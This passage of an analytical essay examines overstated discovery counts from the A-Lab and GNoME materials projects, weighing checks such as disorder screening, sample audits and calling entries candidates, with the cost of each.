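The A-Lab's list was short enough to check in full. The first row below comes from Szymanski and colleagues' correction, and most of the other counts come from Leeman and colleagues' reanalysis of 43 compounds. Some compounds appear in more than one row.

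| Error | Rule that would have caught it | Compounds affected |
|---|---|---|
| The target was in the training data | Compare all targets with the training data | 1 |
| The target made up less than half of the sample | Apply the laboratory's own 50% rule to the final count | 7 |
| The X-ray pattern did not settle what was in the sample | Have a specialist refit every pattern before publication | 4 according to the A-Lab team, 18 according to the critics |
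| A disordered version was known and nothing showed order | Search ICSD with its disordered entries, then require evidence of order | 24 |
| The compound itself was on record | Search the literature before calling it novel | 3 |

Checking the training data and refitting the patterns would have reduced the reported successes from 41 to 36, the total the team reached in 2026. Searching for disordered versions would have affected the claim of novelty more than the number of successes. Of the 35 compounds Yamazaki and colleagues examined, 22 have a known disordered form, so at most 13 could have been new substances.

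The critics found most of these disordered forms by hand. Yamazaki and colleagues' program later found 21 of the 22, missing KMn₃O₆, which is disordered in the positions of its atoms rather than in which elements share a site. The classifier would have been a weaker safeguard, since it missed seven of the 23 products that Jakob and colleagues list as having known disordered forms.

These rules would all have worked best before publication, because the original count is still repeated despite the dispute. A review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with "41 new compounds", though it may have been written before the correction appeared.

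### Changing the search or changing the announcement

Training did not reward GNoME's networks for a higher count, so penalizing the algorithm would have meant changing the search. In line with Cheetham and Seshadri's advice, the search could have replaced similar elements with a common symbol before comparing formulas with its databases. The roughly 25,000 mixtures of three rare earths in the earlier example would then have counted as one formula.

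Restoring the rule that electric charges must balance would have done much less. Most rare earths usually have the same charge, so swapping one for another doesn't change the balance.

Developers of generators can build symmetry into the model instead of adding a penalty. Yamazaki and colleagues compared ten generators trained on the same data and found known disordered counterparts for 3.4% of the crystals from WyFormer, which builds in symmetry, and for 14.2% of those from MiAD, which does not. But symmetry-based models do not always do better. The rate for FlowMM, which places atoms freely, was 4.2%, slightly lower than the 4.5% for the symmetry-based DiffCSP++.

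Changes to the search improve the list for its users, but they would have had little effect on GNoME's publicity. Merchant and Cubuk announced "2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable materials". Removing duplicates and materials containing the scarcest elements from the stable list would have reduced the 380,000 to about 366,000. The 2.2 million would have stayed the same unless the team had also filtered the other 1.8 million structures.

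The simplest way to remove the 2.2 million from the headline was a rule to report only the crystals that stay on the hull after all the new ones are added. The team had already calculated that figure, 381,000, and published it beside the larger one.

Calling the entries candidates until someone made them would not have changed the count. An accurate headline might have been "381,000 candidate compounds, of which chemists have made at least 736". Merchant and colleagues had reason to be this cautious in 2023, because they listed the entropy of mixing atoms and the difficulty of synthesis among the open problems in their conclusion.

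A published audit would have added an estimate of the list's quality. If 20% of the entries are ordered as listed, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate between 12% and 28%. Even an estimate this imprecise would have been enough to stop readers from assuming that all 381,000 entries were correct.

Discounting predicted disorder would have changed the larger claims too. About 40,000 earlier crystals remain on the updated hull. Adding the 61,600 to 77,000 new entries left after the discount gives a total 2.1 to 2.4 times the 48,000 known before, compared with the factor of 8.8 behind the phrase "order-of-magnitude expansion". At the past rate of 2,800 new materials a year, those new entries would be 22 to 27 years of work rather than 800. Both comparisons are somewhat unfair to GNoME because they don't discount the earlier crystals, some of which probably have false order too.

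Withholding credit until a material had been synthesized would have reduced the count the most, to at most 736 discoveries, or 184 excluding those already on record when the project began. The total would also have grown slowly. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compares the larger GNoME release with ICSD and lists only 17 structures as recently made.

### What each penalty would have cost

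| Penalty | Computing | Expert time | Real finds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove exact duplicates | Very little | Very little | None |
| Exclude three scarce elements | Very little | A decision about which elements | Up to 18,138 predictions, few of them practical |
| Treat similar elements as one during the search | Less than the original search | Choosing the groups | Some real ordered compounds |
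| Discount predicted disorder | Little once the model exists | Building and testing the model | Just under 5% of ordered crystals in tests, unknown for GNoME |
| Calculate whether the order would survive | At least 200 processor-hours per entry | Some | Probably few |
| Audit 100 entries by hand | Very little | About 100 hours | None |
| Call entries candidates | None | None | None |
| Wait for synthesis | Little | Centuries for the whole list | None in the end, but long delays |

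The hundred hours for an audit are based on one hour per entry. The 200 processor-hours per entry are based on relaxing two arrangements with DFT, at the 100 hours per structure that Song, Law and Cheng quote. Checking the 92,000 or so entries with suspicious sites this way would take at least 18 million processor-hours, compared with about 20,000 for 100 entries. Cheetham and Seshadri also judged full calculations of disorder too demanding for a search of GNoME's size.

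Treating similar elements as one could have saved computing time by sending fewer candidates to DFT, but it would also have excluded real compounds. For example, lanthanum and lutetium are both rare earths, but lanthanum is so much larger that the two occupy different sites in the known oxide LaLuO₃. A blanket rule would reduce this formula to M₂O₃, the same as the simple rare-earth oxides, and the search would reject it. Song, Law and Cheng's ten experimental crystals, which stayed ordered at room temperature, also support a more careful rule.

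Discounts based on known disordered relatives would also affect real crystals. Of the ordered crystals in ICSD, 6.1% have such relatives, more than eight times the share for GNoME, and Yamazaki and colleagues found a share of 23.3% in MP-20. A match is therefore a good reason to check an entry, but it isn't enough to justify deleting it.

Waiting for synthesis is the most reliable rule but by far the slowest. The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, and at that rate one such laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt everything on GNoME's list. The A-Lab's targets were also all oxides and phosphates, whereas many of GNoME's entries are alloys that would need other equipment. The same laboratory could attempt a random sample of 100 suitable entries in about a month, though identifying the products properly would take longer.

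Research groups can still publish their data if credit is withheld. Of 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project added after GNoME's starting date, 2,202 were also in GNoME's database. If GNoME's list had stayed private until chemists had made its compounds, other groups would have repeated many more calculations.

### What was possible in 2023

Merchant and colleagues could have removed duplicates and scarce elements before the announcement. Identical files are easy to find, and Szymanski and colleagues excluded radioactive elements when they chose the A-Lab's targets for a paper published the same day. Merchant and colleagues had also already counted 45,500 new structure types, using 96 processor cores, and could have led the announcement with that number.

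Following the reporting rules required no new technology either. The team could have called the entries candidates, announced only the total on the final hull, and paid chemists to audit a sample. Cheetham and Seshadri checked their ten entries using only ICSD's ordinary search tools.

A rough test for disorder was also possible. Jakob and colleagues' element-pair method needs only ICSD's records of which elements share sites, and it was right for 75% of the test compounds. It tended to predict too much disorder, so it is too inaccurate for deleting entries, but it would have shown that a list full of rare-earth mixtures needed closer checking.

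The more accurate tests came later. Jakob and colleagues published their classifier in October 2025, and Yamazaki and colleagues published their family-matching program in April 2026. That program relies on *SWORD* (2026), a labelling system that describes ordered and disordered crystals in the same way. Song, Law and Cheng published their eight rules in September 2026. Applying all eight takes about ten minutes of processor time per 10,000 structures, so checking GNoME's whole list would take six to seven hours.

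These tools still make mistakes. As Peng and Zhong point out, MatterGen's developers already matched ordered crystals with disordered ones, yet their test missed TaCr₂O₆, which the classifier flags as probably disordered. The rule limiting distinct sites can reject too many crystals if developers use it as a hard filter before DFT relaxation. Among 260 of MatterGen's candidates for very stiff materials, 61 met the limit as generated and 113 met it after relaxation, so filtering first would have discarded 52 crystals unnecessarily.
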